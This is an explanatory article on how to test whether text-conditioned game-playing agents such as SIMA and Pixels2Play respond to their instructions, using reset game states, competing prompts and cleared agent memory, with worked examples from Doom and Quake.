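# Testing whether game-playing agents follow text instructions: same starting state, different prompts

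## Why playing well does not show that an agent follows instructions

A text-conditioned agent is a model that plays a video game by taking in video frames and a written instruction, such as "collect wood", and producing key presses and mouse movements. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) presented SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that plays commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim with the same view and controls as a person and no access to the game's internal data. Such agents are appealing because a person can steer them, for example by asking for stone and then sending the agent back to the ship instead. But it is hard to establish whether an agent is following an instruction, because it can complete the named task without having used the instruction.

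Researchers write such an agent as a policy, π(a | o, l), which assigns a probability to each possible action, a, given an observation, o, and an instruction, l (for "language"). The bar means "given". An action is the keys and mouse buttons held down and the mouse movement over the next fraction of a second. The observation is the current screen image and, in many agents, some of the frames before it. The agent draws an action from those probabilities, the game advances, and the agent repeats the process with the next frame. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to play*, built an agent called Pixels2Play that does this twenty times a second. Because the agent draws each action at random, two trials (runs from the same starting state under the same instruction) can end differently.

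### Behaviour cloning

These agents learn mainly by behaviour cloning, which means training a model to imitate recorded human actions. For each moment of play, a recording supplies the frame o and the action a* that the player took, and somebody attaches an instruction l to that stretch of the recording. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −E[log π(a* | o, l)],

where E is the average over all recorded moments. The loss is small when the model puts high probability on what the player did. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, start from the same formula for Script2Play, an agent from the games company Roblox, with a scripted expert in place of the human player.

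Any cue that predicts the player's next action will lower this loss, whether it is in the sentence or the picture. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known example from driving. A model can learn to brake when it sees that the brake light is on, because the light and the braking nearly always occur together in the recordings. It then drives badly even though it imitates the recordings well. This confusion is harder to spot when the neglected cue is an instruction, because an agent that responds only to the scene may still play very well.

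### Where the instructions come from

Players rarely say what they are about to do, so someone else has to write the instructions. One easy way is to label finished recordings. For *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020), people watched about 10,000 short clips of a robot's recorded movement and wrote the instruction they would have given another person to produce a similar video. Game researchers now often use a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to write the instructions. For the 2026 version of Pixels2Play, Yue and colleagues prompted a commercial one to infer "plausible instructions" that could have guided the player, and they acknowledge that more than one instruction can fit a recording. In *Player-1* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash infers the player's supposed goal from at most twelve frames and the full timeline of the player's actions,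 so it has information from the whole episode when it does so.

Players can also label their own gameplay. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) had participants play freely and then describe their own actions frame by frame. Unlike an outside labeller, a player remembers some of what they intended. But the team warns that these descriptions are "not causally tied to the player's intent", because players gave them in hindsight.

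In the team's "Setter-Solver" collection, one person, the Setter, watches the game and gives live instructions, while another, the Solver, holds the controls and carries them out. The Setter can affect the game only through the Solver, and the instruction always comes before the action. Abi Raad and colleagues had also used this method for the first SIMA, alongside free play with labels added later. A few smaller sources also set the goal in advance. Yue and colleagues asked for this in a small percentage of their 2025 recordings, and the scripted experts used for Script2Play receive their instruction before they move.

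### When the scene predicts the instruction

Suppose a player walks into a room, sees an enemy and shoots. The enemy prompted the shot, and the shot prompted the label "shoot the enemy". Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, a study of driving models, put this into the notation of causal inference. Let S be the situation just before the action, A the action and L′ a label that somebody writes later. Then

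P(A | do(L′ = l′), S) = P(A | S),

where "do" means that someone sets the label by hand to l′. Rewriting the label on a finished recording cannot change what the player did. Yet P(A | L′ = l′, S), the probability of the action once one has read the label, generally does differ from P(A | S), because the label reports on the action. Behaviour cloning learns from this correlation, and the correlation is useful only to the extent that the label adds something to what the picture already shows.

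If every player who enters the room shoots, every recording of the room carries much the same label and the label adds nothing. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, a robotics paper, give the general limit:

I(l; a | o) ≤ H(l | o).

The right-hand side is the entropy of the instruction given the scene, which measures how uncertain the instruction remains after one has seen the scene. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction narrows down the action for someone who has already seen the scene. When the scene reveals the instruction, the right side is close to zero, so the left side must be too. *APT* (2026) applies the argument to the training loss. If H(l | o) is at most a small number ε, then the loss of the best model that sees only the scene is within ε of the loss of the best model that sees both the scene and the text.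 The paper adds that training will tend towards the scene-only solution because it is simpler, a plausible claim that the inequality does not prove.

If half the players go left at a fork in a corridor and half go right, a label recording the direction gives the model one bit of information, and ignoring it brings a substantial training penalty. If 99 players in 100 go left, the label gives only about 0.08 bits on average. Even then, the penalty applies only around the fork, because elsewhere the players press the same keys whichever way they are heading. Most frames also have no text. In the 2025 Pixels2Play data, attaching each label only to the first frame of its labelled stretch put text on 0.1% of frames, and repeating it throughout the stretch raised the share to roughly 10% to 30%. On the remaining frames, the model trains with a fixed placeholder in place of the text, so it learns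 to predict what players do in each scene without an instruction.

Labels written afterwards often cause this problem, though not always, because a player in free play usually does what the scene suggests. Instructions given beforehand can be just as predictable if the Setter always asks for the obvious thing. Free players who make different choices in the same place produce labels that help a model predict their actions, and Yue and colleagues told their players to vary their style and choices. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer caution that a label which could not have caused the recorded drive may still train a model to respond to new instructions. They have collected both kinds of language for the same driving videos but have not yet compared models trained on each. Liu and colleagues build pairs of tasks in an identical scene, such as collecting all the red targets or all the blue ones, so that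 the opening picture cannot reveal which instruction was given.

Reinforcement learning does not automatically fix the problem either. The SIMA Team trains its agent by imitation first, then rewards it for completing instructed tasks. If the starting state suggests only one task, an agent can earn the reward by responding to the scene and ignoring the instruction. The team's participants proposed several tasks from each starting point, which should help.

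### The carrot, the knife and the cutting board

The same predictability can spoil a test. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a scene that contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, with the instruction to cut the carrot on the cutting board. An agent that cuts the carrot may be following the instruction or just doing the obvious thing with those objects, and a judge who watches the video will mark a success in both cases.

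Lian and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in robotics. They trained a model with the instructions masked out and tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In three parts of LIBERO, each scene goes with a single task, and the model trained without text succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of trials, compared with 92.0% to 98.8% for a model trained with text. In the remaining part, several tasks share the same arrangement of objects, and the model trained without text succeeded in 9.8% of trials, compared with 97.4% for the model trained with text. Judged on the first three parts alone, the model trained without text would have appeared to follow instructions very well.

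### Skill, default behaviour and response to the text

A success rate on the carrot task runs together three properties of the agent. It needs enough skill to bring the knife to the carrot at all. It has a default behaviour, which is what it tends to do in a scene when no text tells it otherwise. And it may or may not respond to the text, in the sense that the sentence changes what it would otherwise have done. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, separate the last two with Bayes' rule:

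P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

The factor P(a | o) is the probability of each action given the scene alone. The factor P(l | a, o) measures how well each action fits the instruction, and it is the only factor that depends on the instruction. If it is the same for every action, the instruction has no effect and the agent chooses its actions from the scene alone.

An agent can score well on a task without following the instruction, as two hypothetical agents show. The first cuts the carrot in 80% of trials, whatever the instruction says. The second attempts whatever the instruction asks but is clumsy, and succeeds half the time at any task. On "cut the carrot", the first agent scores 80% and the second 50%. On "put the knife in the drawer", the first scores 0% and the second still scores 50%.

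Real evaluations can also miss whether an agent follows instructions. Yue and colleagues ran every evaluation of the 2026 Pixels2Play without text, except for one test of instruction following. Their largest model completed a loop of a hovercraft course in 36.8 seconds on average, against 41.1 for the smallest, and human judges preferred its play. These results measure skill and default behaviour, and they would hold even if the model could not use text. Default behaviour can also conflict with the task. In a Quake maze that requires the player to press three buttons, the agent without text often left some unpressed. The researchers attributed this to imitation of expert play, in which skipping a button looks like only a slight departure from the usual route.

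Low scores are ambiguous too. On a set of No Man's Sky tasks, Abi Raad and colleagues recorded a 60% success rate for expert human players, who could read the instructions. SIMA reached 34%, and a no-language agent, trained and tested without text input, reached 11%. Many of the human players' failures must reflect task difficulty, strict judging or disagreement between judges, and some of SIMA's presumably do too.

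Fang and colleagues show that the three properties can differ widely in a single robot model. The model succeeded in 96.9% of trials on the standard LIBERO tasks and in 51.7% when they removed the text. They then gave it counterfactual instructions, which are feasible requests that differ from the ones usually paired with those scenes in training. It carried out the new request in 13.2% of trials and the old, unrequested task in 60.9%. Lack of skill could partly explain the low success rate on the new requests, since the model had little or no practice at those tasks in those scenes, but it cannot explain why the robot completed the old task so often.

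The remedy is to hold the starting state constant and change only the instruction. A tester resets the game to a chosen state, gives an instruction and watches what the agent does, then resets to the same state and gives a different instruction. The agent's abilities and the hints in the scene are the same each time, so neither skill nor default behaviour can explain a difference between the two sets of trials. If the agent made no use of the instruction l, then π(a | o, l) would equal π(a | o) for every l, and all the trials would be draws from one distribution. Single trials would still vary by chance, but a difference that persists over repeated trials must come from the text. This holds however the training labels were produced, because changing the instruction at a fixed state intervenes directly on the model's input, as Martinez-Sanchez and Greer do with their driving models. In 2025,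 Yue and colleagues applied this reasoning to Doom and Quake, which both allow such a reset, and found that the agent's behaviour shifted with the instruction.

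## The basic test, as run in Doom and Quake

Doom and Quake are first-person shooters from the 1990s. Yue and colleagues chose them for their 2025 test because checkpoints (saved game states from which play can restart) were simple to set and differences in the agent's behaviour were easy to see.

### The procedure

The researchers saved one scene in each game. In the Doom scene, a shotgun lies to the left and a door marked with a red cross stands to the right. In the Quake scene, the player has to press a red button on a wall to deploy a bridge. The test then runs as follows:

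1. Load the checkpoint.
2. Give the agent one instruction, or none.
3. Let it play for five to ten seconds.
4. Record whether it picked up the shotgun, reached the door or pressed the button.
5. Load the checkpoint again and repeat, until there are five trials for that instruction.

The Doom test had three conditions: no text, "pick up the shotgun" and "proceed to the red-cross door". The Quake test had two: no text and "move to the wall and press the red button". The 25 trials add up to at most a little over four minutes of play, but at twenty actions a second, each trial contains 100 to 200 decisions by the agent.

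Trials that start identically drift apart as play goes on, because each random choice changes what the agent sees next. Given several minutes, an agent that only explored the area might come across both the shotgun and the door, whatever the instruction. A limit of a few seconds keeps play close to the saved scene, though it also penalises targets that take longer to reach. The paper gives a range rather than a single limit. A ten-second trial gives the agent twice as long to reach the door as a five-second one, so a replication would need to use the same limit in every condition.

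### Reading the table

This prompt-by-outcome table shows the full results of Yue and colleagues, with one row per instruction and one column per outcome. A dash means the outcome does not exist in that scene.

| Game | Instruction | Shotgun picked up | Door reached | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | None | 1/5 | 1/5 | – |
| Doom | "Pick up the shotgun" | 5/5 | 0/5 | – |
| Doom | "Proceed to the red-cross door" | 1/5 | 2/5 | – |
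| Quake | None | – | – | 0/5 |
| Quake | "Move to the wall and press the red button" | – | – | 2/5 |

Each row shows what the agent did in five trials under one instruction. The top row shows its default behaviour in the Doom scene. The agent picked up the shotgun once and reached the door once, so it did neither in at least three trials. The entries in a row need not add up to five, because a trial can end with neither outcome or both.

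Each column shows how often one outcome occurred under each instruction. Comparing the counts within a column reveals the effect of the text, because the target, the distance and the skill required are the same and only the text differs. The counts are 1, 5 and 1 in the shotgun column, and 1, 0 and 2 in the door column. The 5/5 for the shotgun and the 2/5 for the door don't show that the agent understands "shotgun" better than "door", since the door may be further away.

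Some cells count an outcome that the prompt in that row didn't ask for. A plain success rate leaves out these off-target cells. The agent picked up the shotgun in all five trials under the shotgun instruction, but in only one of five under the door instruction, as often as with no text. This difference is persuasive evidence that it followed the shotgun instruction. If it had also picked up the shotgun in all five door trials, its perfect score would not have shown that the instruction had any effect.

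The other off-target cell, 0/5 for the door under the shotgun instruction, is weaker evidence. The agent reached the door only once without text, so the count could fall by at most one. The agent also has only a few seconds, so fetching the shotgun on the left leaves it less time to reach the door on the right.

Off-target cells also help to explain failures. Under the door instruction, the agent failed to reach the door three times and picked up the shotgun in at most one of those trials, so in two or three it did neither. It may have headed for the door and run out of time, or it may have wandered, but we can't tell which from the counts. Recording where the agent was heading when each trial ended would have helped.

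Yue and colleagues call these results "clear evidence" that the model can follow text instructions. *Pixels2Play V0.3*, Player2's announcement of the model, makes a slightly weaker claim, that the agent follows the shotgun instruction consistently well and the door instruction slightly less well. The shotgun result supports Yue and colleagues' claim. The door result adds little, because the scores with and without text, 2/5 and 1/5, differ by one trial, which could easily be chance. The Quake difference, 2/5 against 0/5, is in the expected direction but is also small.

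### Why two competing instructions show more

The Doom test includes two instructions that send the agent to different places, while the Quake test compares one instruction with none. Only the Doom test can therefore rule out the possibility that the agent responds to the presence of text and ignores its content.

This could easily happen, because Yue and colleagues designed the training labels to describe goals and skip frequent, repetitive events such as shooting. Frames with text therefore come disproportionately from moments when the player was pursuing an objective. A model trained on them could learn to do something useful whenever it is given text, whatever the text says.

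Suppose an agent of this sort starts from the Doom checkpoint. Without text, it picks up the shotgun in 20% of trials and reaches the door in 20%. Any text makes it more purposeful, raising these figures to 60% and 40%. A tester who compares each instruction only with the blank-text condition will find that the shotgun instruction triples the rate of picking up the shotgun and the door instruction doubles the rate of reaching the door, so the agent will seem to follow both. But in the full table, the rows for the two instructions are identical, so the agent cannot be using the content of either one.

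To put this in symbols, write P(y | l) for the probability of outcome y from the fixed checkpoint under instruction l, and ∅ for no text. The difference

P(shotgun | "shotgun") − P(shotgun | ∅)

measures the effect of adding this text. The difference

P(shotgun | "shotgun") − P(shotgun | "door")

measures the effect of changing what the text asks for. The hypothetical agent scores 0.4 on the first difference and zero on the second. An agent that ignores text entirely scores zero on both. In the Doom trials of Yue and colleagues, the second difference is 5/5 − 1/5, or 0.8. The matching figure for the door, P(door | "door") − P(door | "shotgun"), is 2/5 − 0/5, or 0.4. Each instruction thus made its own target more likely than the competing instruction did, although five trials leave the figure for the door very uncertain.

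Competing instructions also have a practical advantage, since both trials run with text input on and the agent's speed should not differ between them for that reason. In elefant-ai's *Open Pixel2Play (P2P)*, the public code for the 2026 version of the agent, the tester must turn text input on or off when launching the model and cannot change the setting during a session. Yue and colleagues write on their project page for that version that encoding the text slows the model down, so a trial with text may differ from one without it in the agent's speed as well as in the words. The effect may be negligible, since even the largest model could process about 40 frames a second in the researchers' speed tests and needs only 20.

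A tester still needs the blank-text row to know that the agent had no strong preference for either target in the Doom scene, and that the door instruction did not change how often it picked up the shotgun.

### How the text reaches the model

What the test can show also depends on how the words enter the model. In Pixels2Play, a text encoder, which is a separate model that already turns language into numbers, converts each word or piece of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers. Yue and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged during training and take the average of its vectors:

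x = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n.

The text embedding x is a single vector that represents the whole instruction. For each frame, the model receives x, then up to four vectors that summarise the image, and then an extra "reasoning" vector that gives it more computation before it produces an action. The researchers tried three text encoders, CLIP, Gemma and SigLIP 2, and found that CLIP led to slightly better predictions of human actions in recordings not used in training.

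Averaging the word vectors ignores their order, so any information about word order has to be present already in the individual vectors. Some encoders let neighbouring words influence each vector, which would preserve part of that information. Each word also contributes a smaller share of the average in a longer instruction. The Doom trials show that the agent responds differently to the vectors for "pick up the shotgun" and "proceed to the red-cross door", but not that it understands either phrase as a sentence, because the single word "shotgun" might have worked just as well.

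Any change of wording can change the vector, so a tester needs to record the exact text. The published accounts of this experiment differ slightly in wording. The paper has "pick up the shotgun" in its description and "pick up shotgun" in its results, and Player2 has "red cross gate" where the paper has "red-cross door". These differences probably matter little, but anyone repeating the test would have to guess which version the agent received.

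When there is no instruction, the placeholder for unlabelled frames replaces x. This placeholder is a default vector trained with the rest of the model. Pixels2Play received it for most of its training, so the blank-text rows are a reasonable picture of the agent's default behaviour. An empty sentence or a string of nonsense could confuse an agent that had never seen one in training, and the tester would then be measuring that confusion.

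Yue and colleagues also had to choose how long an instruction should last. Supplying x only on the first frame of a labelled stretch matches how a person would use the agent, typing a request once without saying when it expires. Repeating x throughout the stretch led to slightly better predictions of human actions, but someone then has to decide when to remove the text during play. The researchers therefore repeated each label up to a maximum number of frames in training, and during play they kept every instruction on for that maximum.

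Whether the text appears on one frame or is repeated affects how to interpret a failed trial. An agent that receives the text on one frame has to remember it, and its network can look back over only a limited number of frames. If the agent hasn't reached the door after ten seconds, it may have responded to the instruction at first and then lost it. Repeating the text rules out this explanation while the text stays on.

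Repeating the instruction causes another problem once the agent has finished the task. If the agent picks up the shotgun after three seconds, it may keep receiving "pick up the shotgun" in a scene that no longer contains one. That pairing of prompt and scene should be rare in the training data, where a label ends once the player has done what it describes, so the agent's next moves are weak evidence of how well it follows instructions. Short trials limit the problem, and so does stopping each trial at the first outcome.

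### The maze with three red buttons

In January 2026, Yue and colleagues repeated the test with a newer version of Pixels2Play in a different part of Quake. To unlock a door in a maze, the player must press three red buttons on the walls along the route. The researchers tested models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each of the four models started from the same checkpoint ten times, five with the instruction "press the red button" and five without text. A run counted as a success if the agent completed the maze.

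The instruction raised the success rate substantially at every model size. For example, Yue and colleagues report on the project page that the 1.2-billion-parameter model pressed all three buttons in about 20% of trials without text and about 80% with it. With five runs per condition, that means one successful run without text and four with it.

Their explanation for the low rate without text is that missing a button barely departs from the expert play the model imitates. They base this on the human recordings, in which many players pressed a button while turning around, so the press hardly stands out from ordinary movement. The instruction can help because it shows which part of the player's behaviour matters for the door.

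The all-or-nothing score makes the effect look larger. If the agent pressed each button independently with the same probability p, it would press all three with probability p³. A success rate of 20% would correspond to p ≈ 0.58, and a success rate of 80% to p ≈ 0.93, so the instruction would quadruple the success rate by making the agent about 1.6 times as likely to press each button. The presses are probably not fully independent, since whatever makes an agent miss one button may make it miss the next. Even so, recording how many buttons the agent pressed in each run would be more informative than recording only success or failure.

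Yue and colleagues caution that the model can follow only simple instructions similar to those in its training data. They attribute this to the limited amount and variety of that text and expect more of it to help. The maze instruction is close to the training text. For shooters, they prompted the vision-language model that labelled the videos to record when a player uses a switch to open a door, and gave "press the switch on the wall to open the door" as an example. Quake is also among the training games. They told the labelling model not to use directions such as "turn left", because it sees the video at a reduced frame rate and a direction soon becomes wrong as the player moves. An agent might therefore respond to "press the red button" but not to "turn left at the next corner", even though a person would find both equally easy.

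The researchers conclude that the model "actively conditions its behavior on text input". The evidence is fairly good, since all four models succeeded more often with the text than without it when starting from the same checkpoint. The models share their training data and were tested in a single scene, so the four results are not independent confirmations, but an accident of one training run is unlikely to explain them.

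The maze does not show whether a person could steer the agent both towards pressing the buttons and away from it. The recorded players pressed the buttons, as anyone must to get through, so the instruction pushes the agent towards something it already does imperfectly. An agent that plays more purposefully in response to any text would show the same improvement, as would one that presses more buttons when told to but doesn't stop when told not to. The earlier Quake scene, with its single button and single instruction, has the same weakness.

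Two further instructions from the same checkpoint would separate these possibilities. The first is an unrelated but familiar request, such as "switch to axe", which is another example in the labelling prompt. If the agent completed the maze as often under that instruction as under "press the red button", mentioning the button would not be what affects the completion rate. The second is a request that conflicts with the usual route, such as walking past the buttons to the locked door. If text can guide the agent away from the buttons as well as toward them, the agent should press fewer buttons under this instruction than with no text. The tester would need to count individual buttons to see this, because a completion rate that starts at 20% can't fall much.

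## Returning the game and the agent to the same state

The Doom and Quake tests depend on every trial starting from the same state. Loading a checkpoint returns the game to roughly that state, although some checkpoints restore less than they appear to. It does not reset the agent, a separate program that may still hold frames, actions and text from the previous trial.

### What the state includes

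The starting state has several parts, and each causes its own kind of trouble if the reset misses it.

| Part of the state | What can go wrong if the reset misses it |
|---|---|
| Map and objects | The shotgun is missing because the agent took it last time, so the instruction is now impossible |
| Other characters' positions and plans | An enemy that was patrolling in one trial is already chasing the player in the next |
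| Random-number state | The same shot hits in one trial and misses in another |
| Timers | A lift arrives, a bomb explodes or night falls at a different moment |
| Held keys and queued actions | The player begins the trial already walking |
| The agent's memory of frames, actions and text | The agent carries on with the previous instruction |

Kill counts and queued actions are easy to overlook. In *Cortex*, Malyshau (2026) compared three agents from two saved positions in a Quake level. Each save already had one kill on the counter, so he counted only the kills that the agents added. Many agents also choose several actions at once. The SIMA agent of Abi Raad and colleagues produces eight at a time, and the agent that Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained in *NitroGen* produces sixteen. If the tester reloads the game in the middle of such a batch, the remaining actions may run at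 the start of the new trial.

A game's random numbers usually come from a formula that computes each number from the one before. Restoring the formula's saved value along with the map makes the same "random" events happen again, as long as the player also does the same things. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) uses this method in a robot simulator. It saves the scene and the random-number generators once, when the simulator starts, and restores both before each episode. Restoring them takes about 10 seconds, compared with 7.6 minutes for restarting the simulator, and every episode begins exactly like the first one after a restart.

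A reset doesn't have to be perfect for the comparison to work, but its errors must not depend on the instruction. Let q(s | l) be the probability that a trial under instruction l starts in state s. Take an agent that ignores text, so that its chance of producing outcome y depends only on s. The expected difference between instructions l₁ and l₂ is then

Σₛ [q(s | l₁) − q(s | l₂)] · P(y | s),

where the sum runs over all possible starting states. If the starting states vary in the same way under both instructions, every bracket is zero and so is the expected difference. The variation adds noise, so the tester needs more trials to see a real effect, but on average it doesn't make an unresponsive agent look responsive.

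If the starting states differ between instructions, their effect on the agent's behavior can be mistaken for an effect of the instruction. A tester who runs all the shotgun trials before all the door trials takes this risk, because anything that drifts over the session, such as the time of day in the game, will change along with the instruction. Shuffling the order of the trials keeps the drift from following the instruction.

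### Clearing the agent's memory

Even with shuffling, an agent may respond to an earlier instruction that is still in its memory. According to Malyshau, Pixels2Play has a history of 200 frames, or ten seconds of play at twenty frames a second. Suppose a tester runs a Doom trial with "pick up the shotgun", reloads the checkpoint and gives the instruction "proceed to the red-cross door", but forgets to clear the history. One second into the new trial, 180 of the 200 frames come from the old one, many with the shotgun instruction attached. After five seconds, 100 still do. The agent might well turn left towards the shotgun, and the tester would record a failure to follow the door instruction.

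Leftover text of this kind usually makes an agent look harder to steer than it is. It also invalidates the blank-text condition, because an agent with "pick up the shotgun" in its history is not running without text. Malyshau cleared the history at the start of every episode.

Agents built on language models have more to clear. The history in *SIMA 2* contains earlier instructions, the agent's reasoning and its replies to the user. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of browser games, stores the prompt, screenshot, reasoning and action from each recent round of play. One model's average progress through the tasks stayed between 28.7% and 30.6% whether it was given zero, one or two rounds of this memory. A tester working with similar agents and tasks could therefore switch the memory off with little effect on progress, though performance would presumably drop more on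 tasks that depend on earlier events.

Some agents keep part of their memory between tasks on purpose. When the instruction changes, the robot system in *HeLM* (2026) clears its detailed record but keeps a summary of earlier tasks so that it can use what it saw before. In a same-state test, the tester has to clear that summary as well.

The agent's state also includes its notes and program files. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines an agent that writes scripts and notes while it plays a set of puzzle games. In one game, the control that brings two markers together on level 4 works in reverse on level 5, and all three runs with the model Opus 5 carried the level 4 direction over to level 5. Reloading the level would not have corrected this, because the error was in the agent's files.

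An empty memory is not always the right one either. *ZETA* (2026) presents an agent for a big-budget commercial game. Its input includes the current instruction, recent reasoning and observations, and a separate task memory, which in one example records that the player has already retrieved a car. That record is false if the tester returns to a moment before the player had the car, but if the tester returns to a later moment and wipes it, the agent lacks a fact it would normally have. The cleanest solution is to copy the agent's memory when saving the game, delete any earlier instruction from the copy, and restore the copy with the saved game.

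Changing the instruction mid-run, without a reset, is a useful separate test of whether the agent can switch goals. Abi Raad and colleagues do this in their research environments, where they give the agent one goal and then interrupt with another. Robotics studies have found that such switches often fail. In *DeRail* (2026), researchers trained a robot model explicitly on the instruction "remain still", then gave it that instruction partway through other tasks in 50 runs. Over the next 100 steps, the end of the robot's arm still travelled 41 centimetres on average. *Heed* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a recent robot model had a success rate of 0.40 after a switch.

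These failures could come from a weak response to the text, from the agent's memory of what it was just doing, or from a scene in which the old task is already half finished. Resetting both the game and the agent to a point before either task has begun rules out the last two causes, so only a weak response to the text or a lack of skill can explain a failure.

### Save files and level checkpoints

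The simplest way to return to a state is to load a saved game. Abi Raad and colleagues define each evaluation task as a save state paired with an instruction, so a same-state test of SIMA only requires keeping the save and changing the instruction. They collected save files from expert play and wrote scripts that install the files, start the game, navigate its main menu and load the right save. This works even with commercial games whose code the researchers can't change.

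Loading saves is also slow and imprecise. Developers design save files to let a player carry on, which doesn't require restoring the exact state. A game may restore the player's inventory and quests but put every enemy back in its starting position. Many games save only at fixed points in a level, so the tester can't choose the moment. Abi Raad and colleagues warn that restoring precisely the same state is difficult in games that aren't purpose-built benchmarks, and that loading each task is considerably slower and more costly than in a research environment. Some games have no usable saves, so testers need other methods.

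Testers can check how much a save restores before involving the agent. They can load it several times, compare screenshots, and leave the player standing still for ten seconds after each load to see whether the same things happen. If an enemy enters from the left on one load and from the right on the next, the save doesn't determine that enemy's movements.

*SIMA 2* starts every evaluation from saved checkpoints that are not in the training data. If a test began at a moment from a training recording, the agent could reproduce what that player did next and would appear to follow the instruction if the tester happened to ask for the same thing. New checkpoints make this copying less likely but don't rule it out, because the maps, menus and items are the same as in training.

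Deciding when a trial begins is also difficult, because a loaded game usually starts running at once. Human players in the SIMA 2 study often ran out of time on tasks, some of which allowed only three seconds, and the team attributed this partly to inattention at the start and delays in the system. An agent that receives its instruction half a second after the game loads loses time in a similar way. The tester should deliver the instruction with the first frame and start the clock then.

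### Emulator and engine snapshots

An emulator imitates a games console in software, so it can copy the console's entire memory to a file, called a snapshot. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) used this to build a benchmark from Game Boy games such as Pokémon Red and Bomberman Quest. Loading one of the benchmark's snapshots restores the console's memory exactly, including enemies and timers. The emulator is also deterministic, so the same snapshot followed by the same button presses always leads to the same result.

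The benchmark's developers made every starting state by hand. For each one, a developer played up to the moment where the task should begin and saved a snapshot. The same person then completed the task and stored the part of the screen that signals success, such as a message that the player has obtained an item. Finally, the developer reloaded the snapshot and replayed the task to confirm that the automatic check registered success at the right moment.

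This guarantees that the task is possible from that exact state, which a tester can't assume in a game with locked doors and missing items. But the guarantee covers only one instruction. To use one of these snapshots for a same-state test, somebody would have to play from it to each of the competing targets to confirm that all of them can be reached.

Even an exact snapshot covers only the game. The agents that Ashok and colleagues tested also have a plan made up of subgoals, a hint about the last failed attempt and descriptions of their five most recent actions. The tester has to clear these separately because they are outside the emulator.

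GameWorld, which Ouyang and colleagues released in April 2026, has 34 browser games and 170 tasks, each with a configurable starting state. The benchmark calls a reset function in each game, which rebuilds the starting state from its settings instead of restoring a copy of the computer's memory. A separate script replaces the browser's random numbers with a repeatable sequence. After each reset, the system waits until the game signals that it is ready, so that the agent doesn't start acting during a loading screen.

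The games also output their internal state as a list of values. For a Mario game, this includes the player's position and speed, the number of lives and coins, and the time left. A tester can compare these values after every reset. This is more reliable than comparing screenshots because the values also cover things outside the picture, such as a timer or an enemy.

When an agent loses all its lives in GameWorld, the game can reset and let it continue with its remaining actions, and the final score keeps the best progress from any attempt. This is reasonable for measuring skill, but it would interfere with a same-state test, because the new attempt isn't a fresh trial if the agent has a record of the previous one. A tester should switch this feature off or count only the first attempt.

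Ouyang and colleagues also ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of four agent set-ups. The standard deviation of the overall success rate between runs was 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, or about one or two tasks out of 170. If every task had the same 13% chance of success, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 points. The observed variation is smaller, probably because the agents nearly always fail most of the tasks and nearly always complete a few. They found much larger variation in some games, including Hextris and Wordle. A same-state test uses one scene at a time, so its results can be far less stable than the benchmark's average.

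### Replaying recorded play

Another way to reach a state is to play back the actions that led to it. DeepMind built a complete evaluation around this idea in 2022, called the Standardised Test Suite. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, used recordings of Setter-Solver play in the Playhouse, a simulated house. Each scenario works as follows:

1. The system replays part of a recording. The agent receives the recorded observations, and the system forces its actions to match those of the human player.
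2. At a chosen takeover point, the agent gains control in the same state that the human player was in.
3. The agent acts freely for a fixed time, and the system records this continuation.
4. A person watches the video and marks the first moment of success or failure.

Besides setting up the scene, the replay gives the agent the same recent history as the human player, which an agent started from a snapshot with an empty memory would lack. Because that history is identical for every continuation, the replay also resets the agent's memory.

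The suite has 16 categories of behaviour, such as lifting objects or answering questions about colours, with ten scenarios in each. The team generated ten continuations per scenario, or 1,600 for each agent. To check whether the scores were meaningful, they compared them with live evaluation, in which people gave an agent instructions in real time over about 2,200 five-minute episodes. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the agents in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

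| Method | Rank correlation with live human evaluation |
|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |
| Scripted tasks with automatic scoring | 0.64 |
| Log-probabilities of recorded human actions | 0.46 |

Log-probabilities measure how well an agent predicts what people did in recordings, which is close to what behaviour cloning trains it to do. They did worst here partly because they give every action equal weight, so a decisive choice at a fork hardly affects the average.

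The ordering of the three methods is plausible, but the correlations are less precise than they look. The reported p-values imply that the team compared only about twenty agents. With so few, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the test suite and roughly 0.3 to 0.8 for the scripted tasks. The agents were also mostly variants of one design, so the correlations might differ for a more varied group.

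Each of the suite's 160 scenarios comes with only the instruction that a person gave in the recording, so a success can reflect skill or default behaviour rather than a response to the text. A high correlation with live evaluation doesn't rule this out. In one scenario, the agent has to use a pillow to touch the candle next to a yellow candle. One agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. The Interactive Agents Team concluded that this agent had understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but not the whole sentence, though the agent may equally have had a habit of picking up candles.

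Changing the instruction at the takeover point would help decide between these explanations. The tester would keep the same replay, ask for something else, such as lifting the pillow, and count how often the agent still picked up the yellow candle. Running five continuations with each of the two instructions would take ten trials in total, the same as the current test with one instruction.

The takeover point would have to come before the human player starts on the task. The team says it can be when the instruction is given or later, such as when the player approaches the shelf that holds the requested object. But at that later point, the recorded movement already reveals the original instruction, and the agent may just continue the movement. The tester would also have to replace the original instruction wherever it appears in the replayed history. Otherwise the agent would receive two instructions,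 and the test would measure how well it switches from one to the other.

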